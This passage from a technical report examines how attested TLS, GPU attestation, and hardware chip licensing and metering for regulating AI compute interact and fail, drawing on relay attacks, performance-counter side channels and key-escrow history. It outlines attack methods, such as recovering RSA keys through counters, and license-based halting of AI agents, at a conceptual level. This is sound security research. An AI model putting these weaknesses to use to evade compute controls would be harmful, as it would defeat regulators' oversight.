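Much of the dispute is about what designers may assume. Sheffer and colleagues assume that the TEE generates the TLS key and never releases it. They state that the protocol alone guarantees only that the TEE has access to the key, and the platform has to guarantee the rest. Their argument also depends on where the TLS software runs. If it runs outside the TEE, a compromised host could get the TEE to sign a binder for a different connection. The draft relies on the TEE to check the binder against its own key, but acknowledges that some TEEs sign whatever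 value they receive. For those, the draft puts the check in a small layer of software that must itself be part of the attested system.

Both sides agree on the underlying weakness. In a March e-mail, Reddy (2026) wrote that a client may validate the report and the TLS key independently, which can enable relay attacks.

### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend that developers move attestation to after the handshake. By then, both sides can use a TLS feature called an exporter to derive a value from the connection's secrets, and the TEE can include that value in its report. An attacker with separate connections to the client and the TEE would have a different value for each, so the client would reject a relayed report.

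Moving attestation to after the handshake would also simplify long connections. An attestation report describes the server only at the moment the report is made, so clients may want a new one regularly, such as every hour. TLS has no standard way for a server to authenticate again after the handshake, so Sheffer and colleagues' draft lists several options, including reconnecting. Sardar and colleagues argue that if a system needs attestation after the handshake anyway, attesting during the handshake as well adds complexity but no security.

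The evidence for the alternative is less complete than that against the original. At a SEAT meeting in November 2025, Sardar had results only for attestation before and during the handshake. In August 2026, Sardar and colleagues wrote that they "believe" attestation after the handshake can reach level 3. Sardar also has a stake in the outcome as an author of the rival draft, *Application Layer Attestation* (2026). The two sides overlap, though, since Sheffer presented an earlier version of that draft.

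According to the minutes of the same IETF *SEAT* meeting, Paul Wouters objected, asking how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation has succeeded. TLS renegotiation had a similar problem in the other direction, when servers acted on data that had arrived before the client authenticated itself. Attesting after the handshake therefore shifts some responsibility from TLS to the application, which has to hold back its data until attestation succeeds.

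Some systems may need both. Yuning Jiang, another participant in the January thread, gives the example of a device that attests once to receive its first secrets and again later to get a database password.

As of September 2026, the working group had adopted neither design. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page listed both as individual proposals and showed only a document on goals and use cases as adopted.

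Developers moved faster. On September 4, Privasys, another vendor, switched two of its products from attesting during the handshake to attesting after it. By September 6, Sardar and colleagues had counted 14 published entries in vulnerability databases and vendors' advisories. There were fewer separate flaws than entries, since three entries concern the original discovery in Cocos AI. Three of the advisories, for Cocos AI and Contrast, were rated critical.

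OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), published on September 27, implies that version 1.16.0 contains a fix. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026), published on October 9, lists a critical flaw in Privasys's software for protected virtual machines, including a version for machines with GPUs. It classifies the flaw as a failure to check where data came from, which would not necessarily allow a relay attack.

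### A GPU report that could vouch for the wrong machine

A customer using Nvidia's confidential computing relies on two reports, one about a virtual machine in the main processor's TEE and one about the GPU. The customer also relies on the GPU being attached to that virtual machine.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on the TEEs in Intel and AMD processors. They also found that nothing in Nvidia's GPU reports tied them to a particular protected virtual machine, so a genuine report could be accepted for the wrong virtual machine.

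The cause is a missing binding, as in the relay attacks on TLS. To supply it, one report has to include something specific to the other device or to the connection between them. Using the same nonce for both reports is not enough, because it shows only that both devices answered the same request. Reports from Intel's TDX, a TEE for virtual machines, have 64 bytes for such a value. The software in the virtual machine fills them in, so the binding would depend on that software as well as on both chips.

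Nvidia, AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise for their TEEs. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that the chipmakers do not make these exclusions prominent. All three also promote TEEs for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. HD Moore, a security researcher quoted in the article, says it is hard for cloud customers "to know what they are getting".

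Such an exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the guards at a data centre, but it does not address the finding about GPU reports, because keeping intruders away from a machine does not add the missing information to a report. The exclusion also affects how to read vulnerability scores. Sardar and colleagues compare the relay attack's score of 7.5 with lower scores for several hardware attacks, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. But TEE.fail has no CVE entry or score, so the comparison does not show how serious that attack is.

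### One report for both chips

Employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have since proposed a common format for joint results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) covers virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud that combine TDX with one or more Nvidia GPUs. A verifier checks the evidence from the processor, the virtual machine and each GPU, then issues a single signed result. A customer should release secrets only if every component passes and all of them are bound together.

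Two of the fields address problems from earlier cases:

- *All components bound* says whether the verifier could prove that the components belong together. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown".
- *Purpose* says what the GPU's report was for. A GPU can also attest to its operator for infrastructure checks, and this field lets a customer reject a report made for that purpose. It is a form of domain separation.

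The format lets verifiers report a binding but does not specify how to create one. The field for the binding is also optional, although the profile as a whole depends on that binding. A customer whose software ignores a missing or "unknown" value would be no better protected than before.

A combined verdict can also hide details. In the profile's sample result, the overall status is "affirming" and all the components are bound. Further down, it lists the processor's security version as out of date, with two Intel advisories, and code signing as not enforced on the virtual machine. These are probably placeholder values, but they show why a customer may need to read more than the overall status.

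The profile assumes that the set of components stays the same after setup. If an operator adds a GPU while the machine is running, the earlier attestation result no longer describes the machine, so the platform must block such changes. The profile also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly, for example over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. Developers commonly train large models on many GPUs that exchange data this way, so the profile's guarantee does not cover those systems.

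## How could licensing, attestation and metering interfere on one chip?

Offline licensing is still a proposal, so any conflict between it and attestation or metering is a prediction from published designs. The evidence that attestation and activity counters conflict is stronger. Researchers have used counters to extract secrets from attested machines, and Nvidia's documents show that its GPUs cannot fully offer both attestation and counters at once.

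### One device key, several kinds of message

A licensing scheme might use the same device key that signs a chip's attestation reports. In Petrie's firmware design, for instance, that key could sign the proof of license use. If location checks and meter readings used it too, the key would sign four kinds of message. Sharing it would be safe only if nobody could mistake one kind for another. Mittal and Thakkar broke that assumption with only two protocols, and four kinds of message would make six pairs to check.

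The fix is domain separation, and AI chips already have the means for it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's patents describe a separate attestation key derived from the identity key in each H100. Nvidia could derive a licensing key and a metering key in the same way.

The small security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design mostly avoid the problem because they check signatures and never make them. But Petrie suggests that the blocks could later attest to the computations they have allowed. This would require secret keys, which the main design avoids. A thief who extracted such a key could forge the log of allowed computations but not unlock the chip, provided that the key had no other use. One alternative type of block checks licenses with a secret it shares with the licensing authority, and it would need a second secret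 for its log.

### A license that outlives the report behind it

An attestation report describes a chip at one moment, but a license may last for days. A regulator who grants a license based on a report assumes that the chip will stay as described until the license expires.

On Nvidia's GPUs, hardware blocks any change to the firmware from the time it loads until the next reset (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Both of Petrie's designs start a chip with no allowance when the power comes on. However, a GPU can reset without losing power, and Nvidia has the host do this when a customer finishes with a GPU. If the allowance survived such a reset, the chip could load different firmware and keep a license granted for the old firmware. Every event that lets a chip load new firmware should therefore also clear its allowance. The TPM sleep flaw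 came from a similar mismatch, in which sleep cleared the measurements but left the altered operating system in memory.

According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), operators can replace an AMD processor's microcode and the firmware behind its TEE without restarting the server. A license that depended on the host's state would need a new attestation report after each such change.

An attestation report can also describe the chip's current state accurately but leave out what the chip could do next, such as load older firmware that never checks licenses. Petrie therefore wants reports to include the oldest firmware version the chip will accept.

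### Updates that invalidate a license

A security update changes the firmware and therefore its measurement. If a license is valid for only one exact measurement, installing the update invalidates the license, and the owners who update most promptly lose the use of their chips first. This gives owners a reason to put off security fixes. Such a license works only if the approved firmware does not change during the license's term.

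*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on FlexHEG, suggests licenses that state a minimum version number, which every later version also satisfies. Verifiers would still need the new measurement before the chipmaker released the update, or they would reject updated chips. Nvidia's confidential mode already has a milder form of this dependence, since the *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list minimum versions of the GPU firmware, the operating system and the verifier program.

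The length of a license then determines how long an owner can delay an update. Petrie and Aarne note that a device with a three-month license could ignore new rules for that long. Shorter licenses must be delivered more often, which is awkward for data centres kept off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes at these centres, which let data travel in only one direction, so licenses could come in without any risk of data leaving.

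A one-way link into an isolated data centre is enough if the guarantee processor checks its own version number, but not if the regulator wants a fresh attestation report before each renewal, because the report has to be sent out. Petrie's security blocks have the same problem, since each renewal requires sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces.

Nvidia warns that a verifier working offline may have outdated information about which certificates are no longer valid. An expiry date on that information would limit how long the verifier could rely on it.

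### What a signed reading belongs to

Suppose a chip reports 10²⁰ operations and signs the number. The signature shows which chip made the report, but not when the chip did the work or which training run it was for. Nvidia's GPU reports had a similar gap, because nothing tied them to a particular virtual machine.

A useful reading would include the chip's identity, a session number, the start and end of the period, a fingerprint of the workload and a nonce from whoever requested it. Each reading should also begin where the last one ended, so that a missing period is obvious. Continuous readings would also help with a weakness in attested software records. Petrie and Aarne point out that a TEE can produce trustworthy records of the software it ran, but cannot stop the owner from running other software without it. A count of everything the chip did would reveal that it had done work missing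 from those records.

These requirements are inferred from how regulators would use the readings. Petrie and Aarne have worked out the details for one case, a training run spread over many chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a running total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it counts its own operations twice and gets 5,000 instead of 3,000.

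To prevent this, each guarantee processor creates a session ID when its chip starts and keeps a log with a separate count for every session. It sends this log before any data. The receiver adds any sessions missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for sessions in both logs. A's log then contains counts of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes.

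The count must also cover the same period of work as the data. The sending chip transmits its log before the data, so it could do more work that affects the data during the transmission. The design adds a margin for this work and halts the transmission if the chip exceeds it. A restarted chip counts from zero, which is correct only if no earlier results remain in its memory. Petrie and Aarne therefore require the chip to stay off long enough for its memory to clear.

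Data from outside the cluster might contain the results of an earlier training run, whose operations would be missing from the log. The guarantee processor would record a hash of this data. An auditor would have to confirm that people had created the data, or the owner would have to prove that it had existed for a certain time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a required delay of three months, someone who chained runs together would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

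### Counters that reveal secrets

Metering can also undermine the confidentiality that customers use attestation to confirm. Performance counters count events inside a processor, such as completed instructions. AMD left them visible to the host while a protected virtual machine was running. It considered the risk small because it believed the counters might reveal which program a customer was running but not the customer's data.

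*CounterSEVeillance* (Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, presented in February 2025) showed that this assumption was wrong. Programs often take one path or another depending on a secret, such as one bit of a key. A malicious host can interrupt the virtual machine after each instruction and see from the counters which path the program took. The researchers found 228 types of event that the host could count. They recovered a 4,096-bit RSA key from a single signature in under eight minutes. In another test, they needed an average of 31 guesses to find a six-digit login code, which has a million possible values.

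This is a documented composition failure. The counters and the memory encryption both worked correctly, but nobody had treated the counts as a way to leak data from the protected machine. AMD confirmed the findings in May 2024 and planned to add protection.

Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues report in *TEEcorrelate* that Intel hides the counters of protected virtual machines from the host, and that AMD plans to do the same. This may not be enough, because *Telescope* (2026) describes how a counter on a neighbouring processor core still exposed an RSA key from one of Intel's protected virtual machines, on average to within about one bit.

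Hiding the counters also creates problems for cloud companies, which use them to balance workloads, bill customers and detect attacks. Weissteiner and colleagues propose a compromise in which the processor would hide the exact counts and update the host's copy only after the protected machine had completed, for example, a million instructions. The processor would also alter the reported counts by at most 1,024. They estimate that attacks that now take at most seven minutes would take between one day and more than two years, with almost no loss of processing speed.

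An error of 1,024 operations would not matter to a regulator. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second performs more than 10¹⁸ in an hour, so the error would be less than one part in 10¹⁵. The attack depends on changes from one instruction to the next, but enforcing a limit on training requires only totals over hours or days. Metering and confidentiality are therefore compatible in principle if the chip releases only coarse totals. The evidence so far comes from CPUs, and GPUs would need their own tests.

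### Nvidia's confidential mode turns the counters off

Unlike AMD, Nvidia disables all performance counters in the H100's confidential mode "to prevent their use in side-channel attacks". Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode, which turns them on but disables the security protections. According to Nvidia's release notes, attestation fails in that mode.

A customer who uses confidential computing can therefore have a valid attestation report or working counters, but not both. The cheapest kind of metering that Ansari describes reuses the existing counters, so under Nvidia's current rule it would stop whenever a customer switched on confidential mode. This is a prediction from the documented rule, because nobody has yet adapted the counters for regulators.

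The conflict may become more common because confidential mode no longer slows chips much. When Nvidia ran a large language model on its newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the mode barely affected speed.

Nvidia could resolve the conflict by keeping a counter that only the chip's security processor can read and releasing signed totals that each cover a long period. Until then, regulators would need to treat a chip in confidential mode as unmetered. If their software recorded the missing reading as zero, a chip working at full speed would look idle.

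### A monitor that confidential computing shuts out

For some checks, such as whether a developer ran a required safety test, a monitor may need to read the chip's data as well as count its operations. One FlexHEG option is to plug a guarantee processor into the server as a separate device that reads the GPU's memory directly. Nvidia's GPUs normally allow this, but Petrie and Aarne note in a footnote that confidential computing currently blocks it.

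According to Gu, Stephen and colleagues, the GPU sets aside a large part of its memory, for instance 90%, as a protected region that outside devices cannot read or write directly. It also hides 99.78% of its control registers from the host, according to a later presentation by Gu and colleagues. Both barriers work as intended. Confidential computing treats every device outside the protected area, including the monitor, as a possible attacker.

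Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia might have to change the restriction anyway, so that protected GPUs in different machines can work together efficiently. A general exception would expose customers' data to any device in the server. A safer rule would admit only a monitor that has proved its identity through attestation, and would give it its own encrypted connection.

In another of Petrie and Aarne's designs, the guarantee processor controls the encryption of data entering and leaving the chip, so it can read the data unencrypted. This gives the monitor access but changes the promise to the customer, because one more component can now read all the data. Petrie and Aarne would publish the guarantee processor's design so that developers could check it for hidden ways to leak data. The processor could then release only a signed statement that the developer had followed the rules.

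### Allowances, clocks and counters that disagree

Licensing depends on metering because a licensed chip stops when its meter shows that the allowance has run out. The two can produce different results even if neither is faulty. All the examples here are predictions.

In Petrie's firmware design, a chip marks a license as used when it loads it, and loses any remaining allowance when the power goes off. If the power fails an hour after the chip loads an eight-day license, the chip has used a whole license for an hour's work, so a regulator who estimated computation from used licenses would overestimate it. Power cuts would also use up the fuses that record old licenses sooner. With 100 spare fuse bits and one bit per license, eight-day licenses would last just over two years without interruptions, and each power cut could shorten that by up to eight days. The chip should therefore keep separate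 records of licenses used and work done. It could keep its allowance through a power cut only if it had rewritable memory that its owner could not alter.

To detect tampering, Petrie suggests giving the chip several meters and comparing them. A mismatch would have to carry a penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the allowance. This assumes that untampered meters agree, but processors change their clock speeds to save energy, so counters driven by different clocks may drift apart. Designers would have to measure how much untampered meters differ and set the tolerance accordingly. Petrie's security blocks could also clear their allowances when they detect a sudden change in voltage, which either an attacker or a failing power supply might cause. Owners would therefore need a quick way to replace a license lost to a false alarm.

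Each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip has its own allowance, which falls by one for every operation the block handles. If two blocks start with the same allowance and one handles twice as many operations, the busier block will run out while the other still has half left. The chip needs both, so it will stop working properly. The licensing authority should account for the busiest blocks when setting allowances, and should not treat any one block's count as the total for the chip.

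A license with an expiry date runs down while the chip is off, but a license measured in clock cycles does not. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up running time. They suggest requiring usage reports, which would make licensing depend on attested metering. An expiry date avoids this, but the chip's secure clock must then keep time without outside power.

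In a cluster, one stopped chip can interrupt many others. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Google's AI chips, which are connected in a grid, so a single failure disrupts the routing of data. The owner could ask for all the licenses to expire together, but a delay at the licensing authority would then stop the whole cluster. Storing the next license on each chip in advance would prevent both problems, but each stored license lets a chip run longer after the regulator has decided to stop it.

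A limit on a whole training run is harder to apply because no chip has an up-to-date total. In Petrie and Aarne's shared log, each chip has only the counts that could have affected its own data, so chips may reach the limit at different times. The regulator would have to leave a margin and make the final check on the log attached to the finished model.

### All three in one license

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) combines the three mechanisms. In its mathematical model, the people affected by an AI agent contribute to one side or the other to decide whether it may keep running. If they approve, an authority signs a license that names the AI model, a computing budget, a period and a policy. The chip meters its work against the budget, stops when the budget or the period runs out, and attests to which AI model ran and how much computation it used.

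Such a license works only if the model's identity, the meter and the clock are all correct. To limit the risk, Chandra and colleagues require that the budget be in units that hardware can count, such as operations or running time, and that the chip be able to enforce it without contacting the authority. They also recommend that a decision to stop an agent lead to a pause and a review rather than an instant shutdown.

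### When renewing and updating depend on each other

Three mechanisms can also block one another in a circle. Suppose the regulator renews licenses only for chips with approved firmware, much as Petrie and Aarne's minimum version number would require, and a chip can install updates only while it has a license. A chip whose license expired before it installed the approved firmware could then neither update nor renew. The designs discussed here do not require the second condition, but engineers could create it by accident, for example by running the update program on a part of the chip that stops when the license expires.

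Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips on 14-day licenses, with expiry dates spread evenly over the next 14 days. On day 0, the regulator disallows the current firmware because of a security flaw. The data centre installs the new version at a steady rate over 20 days, in an order unrelated to the expiry dates.

A chip keeps running if its update comes before its license expires. If the license expires on day x, the chance of this is x/20, because that is the share of chips the data centre has updated by then. The average expiry date is day 7, so the average chance is 7/20. The chance that the license expires first is

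1 − 7/20 = 13/20 = 65%

About 6,500 chips therefore stop. They cannot renew their licenses because their firmware is old, and they cannot update it without a license. Even with better scheduling, at least 3,000 would stop, because the data centre can update only 7,000 chips in the first 14 days.

An *update-only license* removes the circular dependency. It lets a chip install approved firmware and attest to the result, but do no other work. The regulator can issue it to a chip running any firmware version, so the chip does not need to update first. The chip installs the new version, restarts, sends a report and receives an ordinary license. In the example, 6,500 chips still stop, but only until their updates arrive, about seven days on average.

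The chip could also accept updates without a license, since the chipmaker's signature and rollback protection already control which firmware it will load. Some existing and proposed designs have a similar restricted state. In Nvidia's full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready, according to Nvidia's release notes. Petrie's off-switch needs a part of the chip that works without a license, because something has to collect the nonces and deliver new licenses.

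To reduce the number of stoppages, the regulator could give notice and keep renewing licenses for the old firmware for a few more days. The disadvantage is that an owner who refuses to update could run the flawed version for longer:

| Notice before the old firmware is disallowed | Chips that stop before their update | Longest an owner could keep running the old firmware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,500 | 14 days |
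| 6 days | 3,500 | 20 days |
| 20 days | 0 | 34 days |

Long notice makes sense for a flaw that endangers only the owner's data, but not for one that lets owners avoid the license check.

Petrie and Aarne discuss another protection for owners, a basic set of rules that nobody could revoke and that would let chips run at reduced speed. But because the rules would be permanent, the regulator could not force owners to replace them if researchers found a security flaw.

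An update-only license adds another interaction that could fail, because chips with old firmware must treat it as permitting only updates. Microsoft's older boot managers loaded supplemental Secure Boot policies as complete ones, and old licensing firmware might likewise accept an update-only license as an ordinary one. The chipmaker would therefore have to build both license types into the first version of the firmware, with a separate signing key for each.

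## Do more layers make a system safer?

An update-only license fixes one bad interaction, but it also adds a second kind of license and another key to guard. Engineers often add mechanisms for *defence in depth*, so that if one fails, the next may still stop the attacker. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker needs to defeat every mechanism or only one.

Suppose a chip has three layers of protection that fail independently, each with a probability of 0.1. If an attacker must defeat all three, the risk is

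0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If defeating any one is enough, the risk is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271

Both formulas can apply to the same layers. Suppose a chip runs only when a license check, a location check and a meter all allow it. Someone who wants to run it without permission has to defeat all three, but a fault in any one of them can stop legitimate work. If each layer can read the customer's data, a breach of any one can also expose that data.

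The figure of 0.001 also requires the layers to fail independently. Suppose all three run on firmware signed with one key, and there is a 1% chance that a thief gets the key and disables them all. The risk becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

which is 11 times as high. A fourth layer under the same key would lower it only to 0.0101, whereas halving the chance of theft would lower it to 0.006. Most of the proposed chip controls rely on the chipmaker's firmware or start-up code, so they have this problem.

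Petrie's off-switch has thousands of security blocks, but copies of one design share its flaws. Petrie therefore describes other types of block that chipmakers could add. Mixing types protects against a flaw in one of them, but not against an authority that loses control of its signing keys.

### Joins multiply faster than layers

A system with n mechanisms has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might interact. Three mechanisms have three pairs, and the 20 in Ansari's taxonomy have 190. Most of those pairs are harmless. For example, two of the 20, cloud billing records and electricity monitoring, share no keys or messages with a license check inside a chip. But counting pairs misses failures like the triple handshake, which needed three features, and 20 mechanisms have 1,140 possible groups of three.

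In a simple model, flaws in how layers combine can cancel the benefit of adding more. Each layer again has a 10% chance of failing, and the attacker must defeat them all. But each pair of layers also has a 0.1% chance of a flaw that defeats the whole system.

| Layers | Pairs | Chance that all layers fail | Chance of a flaw in some pair | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
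| 2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.001% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 190 | Almost 0 | 17% | 17% |

Adding a third layer lowers the total risk, adding a fourth raises it, and 20 layers are riskier than one. If better design cut the risk from each pair of layers to 0.01%, four layers would be best, with a total risk of 0.07%.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also overstates the risk, because many flaws would defeat only part of a system. But each new layer removes less risk than the one before and adds more pairs of layers, so at some point another layer isn't worth adding unless it is well separated from the rest.

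### The case against exceptional access

The best-known arguments against adding a control to a security system come from disputes over encryption. In the 1990s, the US government wanted encryption products to include *key recovery*, also called key escrow, which would let officials decrypt messages without the user's knowledge. Eleven cryptographers and security specialists examined the idea in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997).

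They objected that key recovery creates a new path to the data, one that users cannot control and are not supposed to notice. It also gathers valuable keys in a few places, where they attract thieves, and it is complicated to run. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might request keys, and a recovery centre would have two hours to confirm who was asking, check the court order and deliver the right key.

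Abelson and colleagues also predicted a composition failure. Officers would need cryptographic keys to prove their identity electronically. If the system stored those keys too, someone who recovered an officer's signature key could use it to forge requests for other people's keys.

When British and American officials renewed their demand for access to encrypted messages, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Keys under doormats* that "every new feature can interact with others to create vulnerabilities". For example, *authenticated encryption* uses a single key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so an agency that receives the key to read messages can also forge them. Using separate keys would avoid this, but it would double the computation and give programmers more chances to make mistakes. Engineers also cannot easily test a feature that is meant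 to operate unnoticed.

By 2015, telephone networks had also provided evidence. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, through a feature designed for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone Greece had never bought that feature, which came with a telephone switch upgrade but without the auditing tools that would normally accompany it. Abelson and colleagues add that when switches built to meet wiretapping rules were submitted to the US National Security Agency (NSA) for testing, it found security problems in every one. They also cite the lasting damage from export-grade ciphers.

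The Greek case shows that an access feature can endanger people even when the company that owns the equipment does not use it. But these examples all involve access to communications, so they do not show whether a control that only stops a chip would cause similar harm.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, was the US government's first key escrow product. It encrypted phone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA. Each chip also sent an escrow field containing a copy of the call's key, encrypted so that the government could recover it. To enforce this, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had received an escrow field that passed a check.

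In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that the check did not guarantee government access. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that the receiving chip did not have the sender's device key, so it could not verify the encrypted copy. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, which was too short to prevent fields that passed the check but were useless to the government.

The cipher remained unbroken and users' calls stayed private; only the government's access failed. NIST, the US standards agency, stressed this in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It said the designers had "recognized and accepted" that a user could defeat the access feature with enough time and trouble. It added that such a user would find it easier to buy another device or encrypt the message twice.

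If the designers accepted this, the access feature met its specification, and Clipper was not strictly a composition failure. It is still a useful warning for chip controls, because the device that enforced the rule lacked the information to detect violations. A regulator that checked only the format of a meter reading would have the same problem.

Clipper might have failed even with a longer checksum. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because the database of keys was a very attractive target and the special hardware made otherwise cheap encryption expensive.

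### Combinations that are as strong as their best part

Cryptographers can sometimes add a mechanism and prove that it does no harm. A *robust combiner* joins two schemes that do the same job, so that the result is secure if either scheme is.

Hybrid key exchange, which major web browsers now use in TLS, is an example. A large quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman, while the newer post-quantum methods have had less time to prove themselves. The browser and server therefore use both. They obtain two secrets, k₁ and k₂, and compute

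session key = KDF(k₁, k₂, transcript)

An attacker who breaks one method still lacks the other secret, so the session key stays safe as long as the key derivation function is sound.

Even here, how the secrets are combined matters. If the designers simply used k₁ XOR k₂, an eavesdropper would still need both secrets. But suppose a server accepts altered messages under the same long-term keys, and an attacker can learn the resulting session keys. The attacker keeps the first half of a recorded exchange and replaces the second half with one whose secret, a, the attacker chose. The server computes k₁ XOR a, and the attacker, who knows a, recovers k₁. Replacing the first half instead reveals k₂, although neither method has been broken. Including the transcript in the key derivation prevents this, because any change to the messages produces an unrelated key.

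Licensing, attestation and metering do different jobs, so none can replace another in this way. But signatures from several licensing authorities do the same job, and designers can choose how many signatures a license needs. Suppose each authority has a 0.1 chance of having its key stolen and a 0.1 chance of losing it, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can forge licenses | Chance that lost keys block all renewals |
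|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| All 3 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Requiring a majority protects reasonably well against both dangers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) would allow anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states to set the chip's rules. A quorum is weaker than the table suggests if its members all store their keys in the same type of device.

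Layers of different kinds are less likely to fail together. A stolen signing key, for example, does not disable a guard. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, describes a design that combines seals and signing keys with guards and inspections, so that no seal or key is the only defence. The design also gives the security-critical work to small, simple components, separate from the fast hardware, because small components are easier to check.

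### Making tampering evident

Under Ansari's standard of tamper evidence, chip controls would not have to stop every alteration if inspectors could reliably detect alterations on a large scale.

Suppose an owner has altered a fraction f of its chips, an inspection reveals an alteration with probability d, and inspectors examine s chips at random. If s is small compared with the total, the chance of catching the owner is about

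1 − (1 − f × d)ˢ

If the owner of 100,000 chips has altered 10,000 of them, inspectors who examine 50 chips and recognise half of the altered ones they see have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has altered only 100, the chance is about 2%. Missing a hundred altered chips may be acceptable for rules about very large training runs, because those runs need thousands of chips.

In this case, the owner must avoid detection on every chip inspected, which favours the inspectors. They have this advantage only if they can reach all the chips, including any that smugglers have moved, and if the alterations leave traces. If the owner finds a method that leaves none, d is zero and a larger sample does not help.

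Petrie and colleagues set a higher standard for FlexHEG, whose enclosure is meant to withstand tampering even by states. One reason is that detecting tampering deters only those who fear punishment. The chips are intended to enforce rules against terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it.

The stronger protection also creates a risk, because an attacker who could remotely trigger the enclosure's response to tampering might permanently disable every chip in a data centre. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep this response completely separate from the guarantee processor, which communicates with the outside world.

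### Is a chip license like key escrow?

Both arrangements give a privileged party power over equipment that someone else owns, but that party's key does not always unlock the owner's data. The 1997 report similarly distinguished certificate authorities, whose stolen keys let a thief forge certificates, from key recovery agents, whose stolen keys could expose every customer's secrets.

| Stolen key | What the thief gains | Risk to users' data |
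|---|---|---|
| Key recovery agent's | The ability to decrypt messages | Direct, including messages recorded earlier |
| Certificate authority's | The ability to impersonate websites | Indirect, through future connections |
| Licensing authority's, with Petrie's security blocks | The ability to license any chip | None from the license check itself |
| Chipmaker's firmware key | The ability to load altered firmware | Possible on chips that load it |
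| Guarantee processor's firmware keys | The ability to change the rules and the monitor | Possible, because the processor can read the data |

A licensing authority for the security blocks is therefore more like a certificate authority than an escrow agent. Some other objections to key escrow are also weaker when applied to licensing. Licensing does not have to be secret, so outsiders can test it, and the authority would not have to answer thousands of agencies within hours. Licensing would also affect few products. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

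The 2015 paper's warning about repairs applies more strongly to hardware licensing than to key escrow, because fixing a security flaw in hardware already in use is expensive and often infeasible. The licensing authority can also stop an owner's work by refusing a license, a risk that key escrow does not create.

The comparison is closest for the guarantee processor, because it can read the owner's data. It might also block the chip unless the owner installs new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. Whoever signs those updates could in principle turn a device meant to measure the chip's use into one that spies on its owner. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour more research on such mechanisms, warn that careless designs could increase government surveillance or expose trade secrets.

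Supporters reply that the same hardware could reduce the need for intrusive oversight. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, says developers could prove claims about their AI systems without revealing sensitive information. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, argues that without export controls, preventing malicious uses of AI might require extensive surveillance.

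Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and enabling all parties to monitor the supply chain, because a published design protects owners only if the chip they receive matches it. Owners would need the same assurance about every mandatory update, and enough time to examine it before the deadline.

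## How can the joins between mechanisms be designed and reviewed?

Publishing a design helps owners only if someone examines how its parts fit together. Researchers usually find flaws in the joins after companies have shipped the products. But in TLS 1.3, they found one in a draft, and the IETF corrected it before release.

### An attack on a draft of TLS 1.3

In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2016), Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled draft 10 of the standard in the Tamarin prover, with full handshakes and resumption in the same model. They proved that the draft met its secrecy and authentication goals. They then added delayed client authentication, a feature the IETF was planning that lets a server ask for a client's certificate after the handshake. The combination allowed an attacker to impersonate a client.

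The attack involves a client, Alice, an honest server, Bob, and a malicious server, Charlie, that Alice also uses.

1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each connection produces its own key for later resumption, so Charlie has both keys.
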